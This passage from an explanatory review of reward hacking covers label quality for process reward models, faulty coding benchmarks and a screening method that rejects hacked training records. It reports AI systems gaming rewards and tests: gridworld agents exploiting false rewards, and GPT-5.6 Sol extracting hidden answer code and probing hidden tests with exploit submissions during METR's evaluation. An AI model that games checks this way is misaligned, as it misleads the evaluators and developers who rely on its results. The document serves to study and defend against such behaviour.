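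In the Box Moving gridworld, the agent moves a box by stepping on arrows, and the designers want the box to go up. The full version also has a tile that gives an unintended +5 reward, which the agent can collect most often by stepping on down-arrows. When the agent first lands on the tile, the reward is far from the predicted value, which triggers a check. MCVL then compares two copies of the agent, one that learns from the record of this step and one that doesn't. The first starts seeking the tile, while the second keeps moving the box up. Because the reward predictor was trained on a version of the game without the +5, it scores the first copy lower, and MCVL rejects the record.

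The method needs the long rehearsal. It did not reliably prevent hacking when the researchers compared the agent before and after a single update, because a policy changes only after its value model has begun to rate the new behaviour more highly, and by then the predictor does too. Discarding every record with a surprising reward also worked less well, because some of those rewards were legitimate and the agent needed them to reach the best policy.

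### What the screening achieved

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, to which they had added false sources of reward. In one task, a robot arm earned a bonus of 50 for holding still in a small region. Ordinary agents learned the hacks, but in all seven tasks MCVL agents performed about as well on the true objective as agents trained directly on the true reward. On the robot tasks, they also did much better than a policy that stopped learning after the seed data, so the screening did not prevent them from improving. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on those tasks.

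The researchers also tested a simpler method. They fitted the reward model to the seed data, froze it, and trained agents on its predictions without screening. These agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. This is probably the paper's best evidence that a model fitted to clean data can be enough by itself, although this model predicted the reward one step at a time, not whether the rest of the task would succeed.

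In Absent Supervisor, a gridworld where a shortcut is penalised only while a supervisor is present, nine of the ten unscreened agents did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. MCVL agents avoided this failure. With one of the robots, a single unscreened agent exploited errors in the frozen model, which predicted a reward far above anything achievable while the agent's true performance collapsed. The seed data contained no hacks, but the model still made mistakes in situations the data didn't cover, and training steered the agent towards those mistakes.

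The paper also proves a guarantee that depends on the predictor's accuracy. Suppose its estimates for both copies lie within $\epsilon$ of their true returns. If the new record lowers the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, the copy that learned from it must receive the lower score, because an error of $\epsilon$ in each estimate can't close the gap. MCVL therefore rejects the record. When the trial runs follow the real rules of the environment and there are enough of them, the paper bounds the error by

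$$\epsilon\le\frac{1-\gamma^{n}}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R+\gamma^{n}\epsilon_Q$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the value model. With the gridworld settings, $\gamma=0.95$ and $n=30$, this comes to about $15.7\,\epsilon_R+0.21\,\epsilon_Q$. Even if the value model were perfect, a worst-case reward error of 0.1 per step would mean that the guarantee covers only losses above 3.1. The researchers expect the method to do better in practice, since both copies face the same predictor and many of its errors cancel. But the worst-case error covers every state and action, including the hacks that the seed data leaves out by design.

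### Dependence on the seed data

Without any training on seed data, MCVL performed no better in Box Moving than the ordinary agent. Some runs avoided the hack after 100 training steps on clean data, and all ten did after 300, before most of them had mastered even the safe version of the game. This experiment varied the amount of training but not whether the data contained hacks. A better test of whether clean data matters would give two agents equal amounts of seed data and include hacks in one of the sets.

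For the gridworlds, the researchers got clean data by building safe versions with the hack removed, which requires knowing the hack in advance. For the robots, they recorded random movements, which were very unlikely to set off the false rewards. Random behaviour would not have worked in the gridworlds, because an agent there soon stumbles on the hack.

Clean data also has to resemble the situations that the agent meets later. MCVL detected hacks less consistently when the researchers raised the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten, which had no effect on the rules, and when they removed two walls to open a new path. In Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes every tomato appear watered, the method worked only when the trial runs used a simulator that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. The researchers used the simulator to supply this information, which the seed data lacked,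 much as an auditor would by inspecting the plants.

MCVL gives no protection if the seed data already rewards the wrong thing. The researchers' example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. A predictor that has learned to value boosts would not reject the experiences that lead to this behaviour. For tasks without a safe version, the researchers suggest starting from simpler tasks, human demonstrations or filtered runs. Filtering is a form of audit, and any hack it misses becomes part of the standard for judging the agent's later behaviour.

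## Mathematical reasoning: matching the final answer or having people check each step

None of the loan or gridworld experiments used labels from human reviewers. Mathematics has many labels from programs, which compare a final answer with a stored one at almost no cost, and many from people, who read the working and mark each step. Several teams have trained models on each kind of label and compared the results.

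Process reward models score every step of a written solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied the estimates to score the whole solution. If four steps score 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.95, the solution scores 0.55, mostly because of the third step. Developers can use such scores to pick the best of several solutions or to reward a language model step by step during training.

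### Labels from continuing the solution

Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, generated the labels automatically. To label a step, they gave the solution up to that point to a second language model, the completer, which finished it $N$ times. A program then compared each final answer $a_j$ with the stored answer $a^{*}$. The result can be a soft label or a hard one:

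$$y^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^{*}]\qquad\qquad y^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if any }a_j=a^{*}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The soft label is the share of continuations with a matching answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one matches. The researchers used eight continuations per step and fitted their model to the hard labels. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection and 270,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH collection.

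Suppose the problem is to write 16/64 in lowest terms and the stored answer is "1/4". The table shows invented counts for four possible first steps.

| First step | Valid? | Matches out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide both numbers by 16 | Yes | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Write the fraction as 2⁴/2⁶ | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross out the 6 in both numbers | No | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 4 from both numbers | No | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |

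Crossing out the sixes is invalid, but it happens to leave the correct answer, 1/4, so it gets the highest soft label. Writing the fraction with powers of two is valid, but this completer mishandles exponents and never reaches the answer. In the last row, one continuation corrected the mistake by starting again from 16/64.

With enough continuations, the soft label approaches the probability that the completer will reach a matching answer after that step. This is $P(R=1\mid s,a)$ with a string match as the automated check, so a process reward model fitted to soft labels is a foresight model. With hard labels, it instead predicts whether at least one of eight attempts will match. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, similarly argues that a process reward model should judge whether the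 current step is correct, and that roll-out labels turn it into a value model.

Farquhar and colleagues cite Math-Shepherd's method as a kind of step-level feedback that MONA excludes, because its labels depend on what happened after the step. The completer has the same role as the frozen model that made the loan decisions from slanted summaries. If an agent crosses out the sixes, the completer finishes the solution, and the step gets credit because the final answer matches.

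### Lucky answers, weak completers and chance

Roll-out labels can be wrong for three reasons, and only one of them resembles a hack.

Faulty reasoning can reach the right answer. If the task is to solve the problem by valid reasoning, such a solution has $R=1$ and $C=0$, and the credit it gives to the faulty step is leakage. Running more continuations doesn't help, because their answers match for the same bad reason. But faulty reasoning is often a less reliable way to earn reward than a hack such as trivial tests, which make it easier for almost any program to pass. For example, crossing out matching digits wrongly turns 13/35 into 1/5, so an agent trained on many problems would soon lose reward by doing it. Faults that rarely change the answer, such as asserting a claim without proving it, are the most likely to survive training.

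A weak completer causes a different error, because it can fail after a good step. The label is then a fair forecast for that completer but too low for a stronger agent. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a model fitted to roll-out labels giving only 40 out of 100 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23. An agent trained on such scores may abandon good methods, but it gains nothing by cheating.

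Finally, eight continuations are a small sample. If half of all possible continuations would match, a sample of eight has three to five matches only about 71% of the time. This noise is as likely to raise the soft label as to lower it, and larger samples reduce it.

Hard labels behave differently because one continuation that matches the stored answer is enough to make a step's label positive. If the completer reaches that answer after a faulty step with probability $p$, then with $N$ continuations the step gets a positive label with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p=0.1$, this is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. Wang, Li and colleagues compared hard labels with their own hand labels for 160 GSM8K steps. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations but became less accurate with more, which they attributed to false positives.

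A completer can also correct a faulty step, as in the last row of the table. Xie and colleagues count this as a false positive, because a wrong step is labelled correct. But the label may still be accurate as a forecast, since the finished solution reached the right answer by valid reasoning. Whether the label is an error therefore depends on whether the model should judge the step or predict the outcome.

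Stronger completers probably repair more mistakes, which may explain why they didn't produce better step labels in Xie and colleagues' tests. The researchers compared hard labels with human ones on part of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5% across seven completers. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematical model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. These figures are much lower than the 86% that Wang, Li and colleagues found, probably because GSM8K is easier and PRM800K consists mostly of wrong solutions chosen for being convincing.

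### Paying people to read the steps

PRM800K contains about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels, then dropped those used for quality control and those on tasks that a labeller couldn't complete. For the main phase, they accepted only labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of a 30-question screening test, and they later removed people whose work got worse. Labellers saw the stored final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one route to the answer.

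Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step. Each label is therefore a judgement of the step itself, closer to a MONA overseer's judgement than to an audited outcome. The labels yield an audited outcome only when someone has checked every step of a finished solution. They also contain little foresight, since a series of valid steps can still fail to reach a solution. The scoring method that worked best for Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive, which discarded the labellers' information about progress.

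The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that their current model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model must have misjudged at least one step. In simulations, this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. However, only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K reached the right answer, so the dataset can include few cases where faulty reasoning did so. Someone auditing for hacks would have to look mainly at accepted outcomes, which this selection mostly leaves out.

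The resulting model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. The researchers also tested it on recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions per question. It was right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model trained on a set about ten times as large and labeled by string matching. The two models learned from different solutions as well as different labels, so this comparison can't show how much the labels contributed.

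In some later projects, people check automatic labels instead of supplying the training data. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies roll-out labelling to software testing. The researchers inspected 450 step labels and corrected 46, about 10%. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers systems that search for information before answering. Its team labelled the steps of 50 runs by hand and agreed with a model judge on 84% of the steps.

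*PRO-Step* also compared the judge's decisions with a frontier model's, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 for answers but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a passage added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of this check, but the gap suggests that a step's usefulness is much harder to audit than a final answer.

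### Comparing the label sources

Lightman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which only the labels differed. They trained small outcome reward models on identical solutions. Some learned to predict whether the final answer matched, and others learned to predict whether the team's large process reward model labeled the whole solution correct. They used the large model because human labels would have been too expensive.

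The small models trained on the large model's verdicts did noticeably better at choosing among as many as 500 solutions, even though the test counted only final answers. The researchers attribute this to the large model's better labels for solutions that had right answers but wrong reasoning. They warn that such solutions may be unusually prominent in MATH. A third group, trained on the large model's verdicts on individual steps, did better still.

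Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to training the same foresight model on automated outcomes and on audited ones. Each small outcome model was trained to predict the verdict at every token, including early ones, but the researchers used only its last prediction to choose among solutions. The experiment therefore shows that better verdicts improved the models' judgement of finished solutions, but not whether they improved forecasts made halfway through.

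Zhang and colleagues compared labels from roll-outs, a model judge and people by training a seven-billion-parameter model on each set. The roll-out and judge labels covered the same solutions, and the judge was a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They took the human labels from PRM800K and trained a fourth model on Math-Shepherd's published roll-out labels.

One test was ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first error in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero. In the other test, the model chose one of eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers checked only whether the final answer was right.

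| Label source | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd roll-outs | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Qwen team's roll-outs | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Relabelling the same solutions with the judge instead of roll-outs raised the score by 6.4 points. The human-labelled model scored another 10 points higher with less than a third of the samples, but it also learned from different solutions. Its advantage was greatest on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, it scored 44.3 and the Qwen team's roll-out model scored 19.8. On the easier GSM8K, the roll-out model led by 74.0 to 68.2.

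When the models chose among eight solutions, the roll-out model beat the human-labelled one by one point, but a majority vote among the eight answers beat all four models, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues consider this test biased because it counts any matching answer as a success, so a model gains nothing by rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty working. Developers who evaluate a foresight model with the same automated check that supplied its labels face a similar problem, because they can mistake leakage for accuracy.

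How step scores are combined into a score for the whole solution also matters. Each roll-out score is a forecast of the same final result, so multiplying them counts that result several times. Four forecasts of 0.8 multiply to 0.41, although the predicted probability of success is still 0.8. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked better than the product for models trained on roll-outs, while the product or the minimum worked better for models trained on human or judge labels.

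### Right answers with faulty working

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that most resemble hacks, those with a right answer but at least one faulty step. The totals below are calculated from the percentages they report for each collection of problems.

| Labels used in training | Errors correctly located, out of 521 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd roll-outs | 19 | 4% |
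| People (PRM800K) | 174 | 33% |
| Roll-outs and judge, where they agree | 290 | 56% |

The model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels missed nearly all of these errors. The model trained on PRM800K's human labels did much better, even though few of the solutions in that dataset reached the correct answer, but it still missed two-thirds of the errors. Part of the difference may come from the training solutions, since a version of GPT-4 wrote those in PRM800K and weaker language models wrote Math-Shepherd's.

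The best result came from a model trained without human step labels. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the roll-outs and the judge agreed on where its first error was, which left about 40% of their 860,000 samples. A model trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the roll-out labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

They filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million for the model in the last row of the table, which reached an F1 of 73.5 on all of ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the judge. The larger dataset probably accounts for some of the model's lead over the human-labelled one. The filter works because the two sources make different mistakes. Roll-outs miss a bad step that still leads to a matching answer, but the judge reads the step and may flag it. Errors that both miss remain in the data.

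### Correcting labels with the model's own predictions

Xie and colleagues tried to repair roll-out labels instead of discarding the doubtful ones. They began with 128,000 solutions, containing about a million steps, and corrected the labels in two stages.

In the first stage, a small language model reads the continuations that reached the right answer. If a later step explicitly corrects the step they are labelling, that continuation no longer counts in the step's favour. In the second stage, the researchers fit a process reward model to the revised labels and compare its prediction for each step, $r$, with the label, $y$. They then set

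$$y_{\text{new}}=\begin{cases}r&\text{if }|r-y|>\delta\\y&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and refit the model. They do this three times, with $\delta$ falling from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1.

Training on the original roll-out labels gave an F1 of 30.4 on ProcessBench. The first stage raised it to 44.3 and the second to 57.4, slightly above the 56.5 of Zhang and colleagues' model trained on human labels. Xie and colleagues used human step labels only to check label quality, not for training. In that check, the first stage raised the labels' agreement with people only from 66.5% to 69.3% for the combination of completer and judge used in training, so many errors remained.

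Neither stage targets the error that resembles a hack. The first removes credit only when a continuation corrects the mistake, so a solution that never corrects it and reaches the right answer by luck keeps its label. The second depends on the model's predictions differing from its labels, which should work well for scattered errors. But if roll-outs consistently lead to a certain kind of faulty step being labeled correct, the model will probably learn to predict that label, and the label will stay. An auditor's verdict is useful here because it doesn't depend on the roll-outs or on the model trained on them.

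*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a way to generate step labels without human annotation or reference answers. This would extend process reward models to problems without a known answer, but it would also remove the reference answers that provide the only external check on roll-out labels.

### Training an agent on the scores

Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the model that wrote the solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on finding errors and choosing answers. Xie and colleagues did the same, and say they lacked the computing power for reinforcement learning. A model that is good at finding errors in existing solutions may do much worse on solutions from an agent that has trained against it.

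Wang, Li and colleagues trained agents on their scores, using proximal policy optimization with a reward after each step. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, an open language model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Using an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. These figures count matching final answers, so they would not reveal whether the agent had learned to take more faulty steps that usually lead to the right answer.

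One of their results could be a sign that the agent learned to write steps that score well whether or not they are right. Before the training, choosing among 256 solutions with the process reward model gave 37.3% accuracy on a sample of 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After the training, the majority vote did better, with 42.3% against 41.1%. The researchers think that their reward model was too weak to supervise the improved agent. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to read solutions with right answers from before and after the training and compare how many contain faulty steps.

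Lightman and colleagues argue that step-by-step supervision is inherently safer than rewarding outcomes because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. But the ordinary agents in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments also received rewards for individual steps and still learned multi-step hacks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes process reward models as learned verifiers that can themselves be gamed. It uses this to argue for replacing them with programmed checks, but doesn't measure how often the gaming happens.

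Accurate human labels could also reward the wrong behaviour if they measure only whether each step is valid. In the first phase of PRM800K, where labellers guided solutions one step at a time, many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made very little progress. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.99 to a harmless restatement of the problem and 0.90 to a difficult but useful deduction. A one-step agent rewarded with these scores would keep restating the problem. A foresight model trained on audited outcomes could avoid this by scoring each step on whether it leads to a valid solution, as long as the auditors read the working as well as the answer.

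## Coding agents: passing tests, cheating runs and code that survives review

A mathematics problem usually has one final answer, so a string match seldom rejects a correct solution. Correct solutions to a programming problem can have little text in common, so the usual automated check runs the agent's code against a set of tests. Tests can accept a wrong program, as the trivial tests for the triangle problem did, or reject a correct one. Audits of widely used test sets have found many errors of both kinds.

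### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on an issue, a bug report or request that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the issue and the old code and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch succeeds only if it passes every one of a set of tests that the agent never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Others already pass on the old code and should still pass afterward, to check that the patch broke nothing else.

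Developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests sometimes depend on details of that fix. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to filter out problems with such tests. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 they kept became SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which the company's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. They found that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) still had serious faults.

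In about 49 problems, the tests required a detail that was not in the issue. One issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so an agent that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails with an import error. In about 26 more, the tests covered behaviour outside the issue. One issue reports that a function in a mathematics library misses a single root, but the developers' fix resolved three issues and the tests check all three.

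The 59.4% applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them, and faulty tests would be more common there. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. Selecting failed problems also hides tests that are too lenient, because an agent tends to pass those.

Some models could pass the faulty tests because they had seen the developers' fix during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A foresight model fitted to these labels could learn to rate recalling a project's later versions above reading the issue carefully.

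OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public problems. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran tests and read the code for each flagged problem, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five engineers reviewed each problem.

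| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Problems reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Faulty, according to engineers | 82 | 249 |
| Faulty, according to agents and a researcher | – | 200 |
| Faulty share of the whole set | at least 16% | 27% to 34% |

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 34% of the problems are faulty, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 66%, so the best models must also be passing many faulty ones. They may be guessing or remembering what the tests check for, or benefiting from tests that check too little.

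These audits mostly measure one term in the identity for label error, the chance that the check rejects good work. Moya and colleagues set this term to zero, which would be a poor approximation here.

### Tests that accept unfinished work

The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro named low coverage, meaning tests that an incomplete fix can pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The figure in the agent review was 4.1%, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. People may be better at noticing what a test leaves out, but the engineers were also more willing to call any problem broken.

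Both errors also occur in training data. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) examines SWE-Gym, a set of problems for training agents. After the researchers repaired 154 faulty problems, an untrained base model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts at each. Its results didn't change on 92 problems they had left alone. This suggests that faulty problems had caused some of its earlier failures.

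The same researchers found 484 patches that had passed the tests but were wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if they could run an example that exposed the mistake, so they left another 172 undetermined even though both sets of reviewers judged them incorrect. They then wrote 493 extra tests, which caught 264 of the 484. They could add no tests for 81 problems, usually because the developers' patch was the only correct one, and they needed a second correct patch to confirm that a new test wasn't too strict.

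An agent could write its own extra tests, but it may make the same mistake in the test as in the patch. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that appears only when a list is empty. An agent that overlooks this case fixes the function for ordinary lists, tests it only on those, and concludes that the bug is gone.

The researchers gave the test-writing to a separate agent that never saw the patch. On SWE-bench Verified, their repair agent solved 61.2% of problems without any generated tests. It solved 57.3% with tests from a copy of the same base model and 65.3% with tests from the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Weak tests were worse than none, probably because they led the agent to revise patches that were already correct. After the researchers trained both agents, the pair solved 72.6%. The test-writing agent earned reward when its tests failed on the old code,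 passed on the developers' fix and separated correct patches from incorrect ones. But the researchers used hidden tests in the benchmark's style to determine which patches were correct, so errors in those tests can carry over to the new ones.

### Asking maintainers whether they would merge

A maintainer looks after an open-source project and decides which changes to merge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would merge patches written by agents. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, without knowing who or what had written each one.

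The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, though they judged the patches to be 90% of the way to mergeable on average. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, an agent with acceptable patches for 34% of issues has an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the agents still scored 24 percentage points lower on average in maintainer review than on the tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

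Dividing by 0.68 corrects an average but doesn't show which patches the maintainers misjudged. A foresight model trained on these decisions would have to learn from the individual verdicts, so agreement among several maintainers would make a better audited label than one maintainer's decision.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. Leaving the issue unresolved is always a failure, but a working patch that ignores the project's conventions is one only if the intended task was to produce code that the project could keep. Developers have to decide what counts as failure before they collect audited labels, because that decision changes what the foresight model predicts.

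The review was not entirely realistic. Maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor would. But the maintainers also ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing mergeable code.

METR also looked for good patches that the tests had rejected. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches and found a valid one for 1 of 27 issues. That is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing and METR didn't. With only 27 issues, the true rate could also be as high as 19%.

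An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 issues from two other projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 patches, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. One of those four didn't work properly, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing patch, about a third of the time the original developers had taken for the whole job. METR also had to throw out several runs in which the agent had found the developers' solution online, because test results couldn't distinguish these runs from honest successes.

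### Three labels for a cheating run

When cheating is common, a study's result can depend on whether researchers exclude the cheating runs or relabel them. Excluding them may do little harm in a small study with only a few such runs.

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. Those submissions were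 setup actions, since they were useful only for passing the tests later.

METR's measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. As *How to game the METR plot* explains, METR finds it by fitting a logistic curve to the results. Such a curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}\mid t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

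where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the probability is one half. The curve is a very simple success predictor with a single input, and a few long tasks can move it a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because it completed none lasting two to four.

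METR fitted the curve for GPT-5.6 Sol with three different labels for the cheating runs.

| Label for cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the general trend, it believes the model was not much more capable than its competitors.

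An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. An agent makes 100 attempts at two-hour tasks, with 75 honest successes, 5 cheating runs and 20 honest failures. It also makes 100 attempts at 32-hour tasks, with 10 honest successes, 60 cheating runs and 30 honest failures. If $q$ is the share of honest successes and $c$ the share of cheating runs, the success rate is $q$ when cheating counts as failure, $q+c$ when it counts as success, and $q/(1-c)$ when cheating runs are discarded.

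| Label for cheating runs | Success at 2 hours | Success at 32 hours | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 75% | 10% | 5 hours |
| Discarded | 79% | 25% | 9 hours |
| Success | 80% | 70% | 2,500 hours |

Counting cheating runs as successes makes the curve almost flat, so it reaches 50% only far beyond the longest task in the data. Discarding them also skews the curve. Compared with counting them as failures, it barely changes the success rate for short tasks but multiplies the rate for long ones by two and a half, because it removes most of the long runs from the denominator.

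An agent is more likely to cheat when it is stuck, so discarding its cheating runs leaves a disproportionate share of runs that it found manageable, even among tasks of the same length. Discarding would be harmless if cheating were unrelated to whether the agent could have succeeded honestly. If the agent cheats on every attempt at a task, that task drops out completely, and the curve has to be fitted to easier ones. This happened to METR, which was left with no data for several informative long tasks and an interval that extended to 11,400 hours.

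The same choice arises when developers clean up the training data for a foresight model. In the triangle example, every 100 runs with trivial tests led to 20 correct programs, 75 hacks and 5 honest failures. If developers delete the hacks, 20 of the remaining 25 runs are successes, and trivial tests score 0.80. Thorough tests still score 0.60, so the worse action stays ahead even though no hack counts as a success. The model would be predicting success on condition that the agent doesn't cheat, which is of little use for an action that usually leads to cheating. Labelling the hacks as failures gives trivial tests the correct score of 0.20.

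METR's standard rule may be too harsh as a measure of ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. That objection doesn't apply to a foresight model for training, which should predict whether the agent will do the task in a permitted way. All three estimates also depend on how well METR detected cheating, because any cheating it missed was counted as a success.

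### Labels from real use

Outside benchmarks, there are often no hidden tests, but developers can look at what people did with the agent's code instead. Wang and colleagues built their critics from the records of OpenHands, a platform where people work with coding agents. They divided 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent declared the work finished.

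They used two outcomes as labels. A segment counted as merged if it contributed to a proposed change that the project accepted. All segments that contributed to the same change received the same label, even those whose code the user later threw away. Only 9,750 segments, or 6%, could be linked to a change.

The other label, code survival, gives credit to individual segments. A commit is a saved batch of changes. Suppose $K_i$ is the set of commits that came from segment $i$, commit $k$ added or modified $n_k$ lines, and $f_k$ of those lines were still there in the final merged change. Then

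$$\text{survival}_i=\frac{\sum_{k\in K_i}f_k}{\sum_{k\in K_i}n_k}$$

If a segment produced commits of 120 and 80 lines, and 90 and 30 of those lines remained, its survival is (90 + 30)/(120 + 80), or 0.6. The researchers tried three ways of turning this number into a training label. The strictest counted only a survival of 1 as success, so this segment would be a failure. Another required only 0.5, so it would be a success. The third used the survival value as the label, so the critic had to predict 0.6.

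Only 5,349 segments, about 4%, have a survival label. Many of the others produced no commit, and when the researchers weren't sure which segment a commit came from, they didn't assign a label.

To learn from the other 96%, they defined 24 features that a reader can judge from the conversation alone. Thirteen concern the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, repeating a failed action, adding things nobody asked for, or taking risky steps without permission. Nine concern the user's next message, including its general tone and whether the user corrected the agent or asked it to undo something. The last two record technical failures, separating those the agent caused from those it didn't.

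OpenAI's model o3 labelled the features in every segment without seeing whether the code was merged or survived. The critic, a language model with four billion parameters, then learned to predict the features and the outcome together. This meant it could learn to recognise features such as inadequate testing even from segments with no known outcome. The researchers measured how well the critic reproduced o3's labels but not whether people agreed with those labels.

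The critic scores a segment after the agent has finished it, so its score doesn't show which individual edits were useful. But it does predict whether the code will survive, which depends on what the user and the agent do in later segments that the critic isn't given.

### How well the critics predicted outcomes

AUC, the chance that a critic scores a random success above a random failure, is a better measure here than accuracy. About three-quarters of the test segments belonged to merged changes. A critic trained only on benchmark runs predicted a merge for nearly every segment, so it was right 75% of the time. Its AUC of 0.48 shows that it couldn't distinguish segments of merged changes from the rest.

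| Training data | AUC for merging | AUC for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs with test results | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| With real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| With real outcomes and the 24 features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

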